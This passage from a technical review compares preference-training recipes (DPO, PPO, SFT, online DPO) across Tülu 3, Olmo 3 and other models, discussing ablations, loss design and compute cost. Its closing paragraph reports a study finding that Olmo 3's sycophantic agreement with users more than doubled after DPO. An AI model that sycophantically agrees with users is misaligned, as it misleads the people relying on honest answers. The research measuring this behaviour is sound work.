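The Tülu 3 team compared DPO on pairs written entirely by other models, pairs in which the SFT model always wrote one response, and a mixture of the two, using the same prompts. Including the SFT model's responses raised the average score after DPO, but the report shows this only in a chart, so the size of the gain is unclear. The SFT model wrote its responses once, before DPO began, so they were on-policy only at the start of training.

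The team's comparison of losses is less informative. Starting from a checkpoint that averaged 55.7, ordinary DPO reached 55.2, the better of two PPO runs 55.5 and the better of two SimPO runs 52.9. The developers chose a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length, after its best run reached 57.3. But that version had six runs, the worst scoring 46.8, and the other losses had one or two each. With the best settings, changing only the number of training passes from one to three lowered the score to 53.4.

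*Olmo 3* has the most useful ablations for this question. Further SFT on the chosen responses from the preference data lowered the model's score on every evaluation, while DPO on the same data improved performance. This matches what Geng and colleagues found with weaker models' text, and *Olmo 3* uses their method of pairing a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's. The DPO gain therefore came from the contrast between responses in the fixed pairs, not from a better teacher or fresh samples.

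The Olmo team then ran reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps from both the SFT model and the DPO model. The DPO model stayed ahead, although the SFT model nearly caught up on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The contrastive stage therefore still helped when reinforcement learning on fresh samples followed it. The two runs used different prompts because the team filtered them separately for each starting model, but this is one of the few published tests of how the stages combine.

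*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, retrained the same three Olmo 3 stages. The DPO stage made one pass over fixed preference pairs. The GRPO stage then trained for 450 steps on responses sampled from the model itself, in groups of eight at a temperature of 1.0.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested Rafailov and colleagues' advice to run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, using preference pairs from a different series of vision-language models. Running SFT first gave the lowest final loss and the highest accuracy at ranking the pairs. These results are weak evidence that the model generates better responses, since Tang and colleagues found that ranking accuracy barely predicts win rate.

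OffSeeker's preference tuning used no fresh samples because generating them is resource-intensive. The SFT model made several attempts at each task, and each of the two best was paired with each of the two worst, giving four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. As in the original DPO recipe, the data is on-policy only at the start.

The developers of Phoenix-VL made the opposite choice, and they say that online DPO avoids a mismatch between the model and its data. A reward model gives the probability $p$ that one response beats the other, and they use $p$ to weight both sides of the DPO loss. In the usual form of such a loss, with $\Delta$ as the gap in implicit reward, each pair contributes

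$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This loss is lowest at $\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.2 when the judge is 55% sure and 2.9 when it is 95% sure. An uncertain label therefore gives the policy a small target gap instead of always rewarding a larger one. Phoenix-VL improved on alignment tests after this stage, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether offline DPO would have done as well.

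### What adoption can show

The Allen Institute's choices show how much compute affects a training recipe. In June 2024, Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model as the best way to learn from preferences. Five months later, the Tülu 3 team chose DPO instead. In their comparison, PPO scored about the same as DPO or slightly lower, and it took 28 hours on two machines while DPO took 4 hours on one, or about 14 times the machine time. They trained the reward model only once and say that PPO might have done better with more tuning. Their choice shows that DPO performed well enough for the compute it used, but it doesn't show that fresh samples have no value.

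The same team did use fresh samples for tasks where a program could check the answers. The final 8B reinforcement learning run took 65 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10 hours for DPO. It raised the score on school mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6% and the average over all benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70B model's average rose by only 0.1. In an earlier test, adding a reward model's scores to the program's checks gave worse results than using the checks alone.

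The price and reliability of the judge probably explain much of this division. Checking a mathematics answer costs almost nothing and gives few wrong labels, so a run can score millions of new responses. Using a large language model to judge open-ended answers costs money for every new pair, and a cheaper reward model makes more mistakes. Pan and colleagues describe Tülu 3's compromise, in which the model writes one batch of responses before DPO and the developer mixes them into the fixed pairs.

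Counting recipes also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 come from the same institute and use the same sequence of stages, so they are closer to one decision than to three. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed applied studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that a growing share combine SFT with reinforcement learning. They link the trend to better training software and more preference datasets, which would make a method more popular even if its results stayed the same. Their 2025 figures are partly projections.

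Finally, developers choose recipes by the scores they track. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with users. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs that contrast a stronger model with a weaker one raised the rate more than training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The same kind of contrast also improved Olmo 3's benchmark scores, which don't measure sycophancy.
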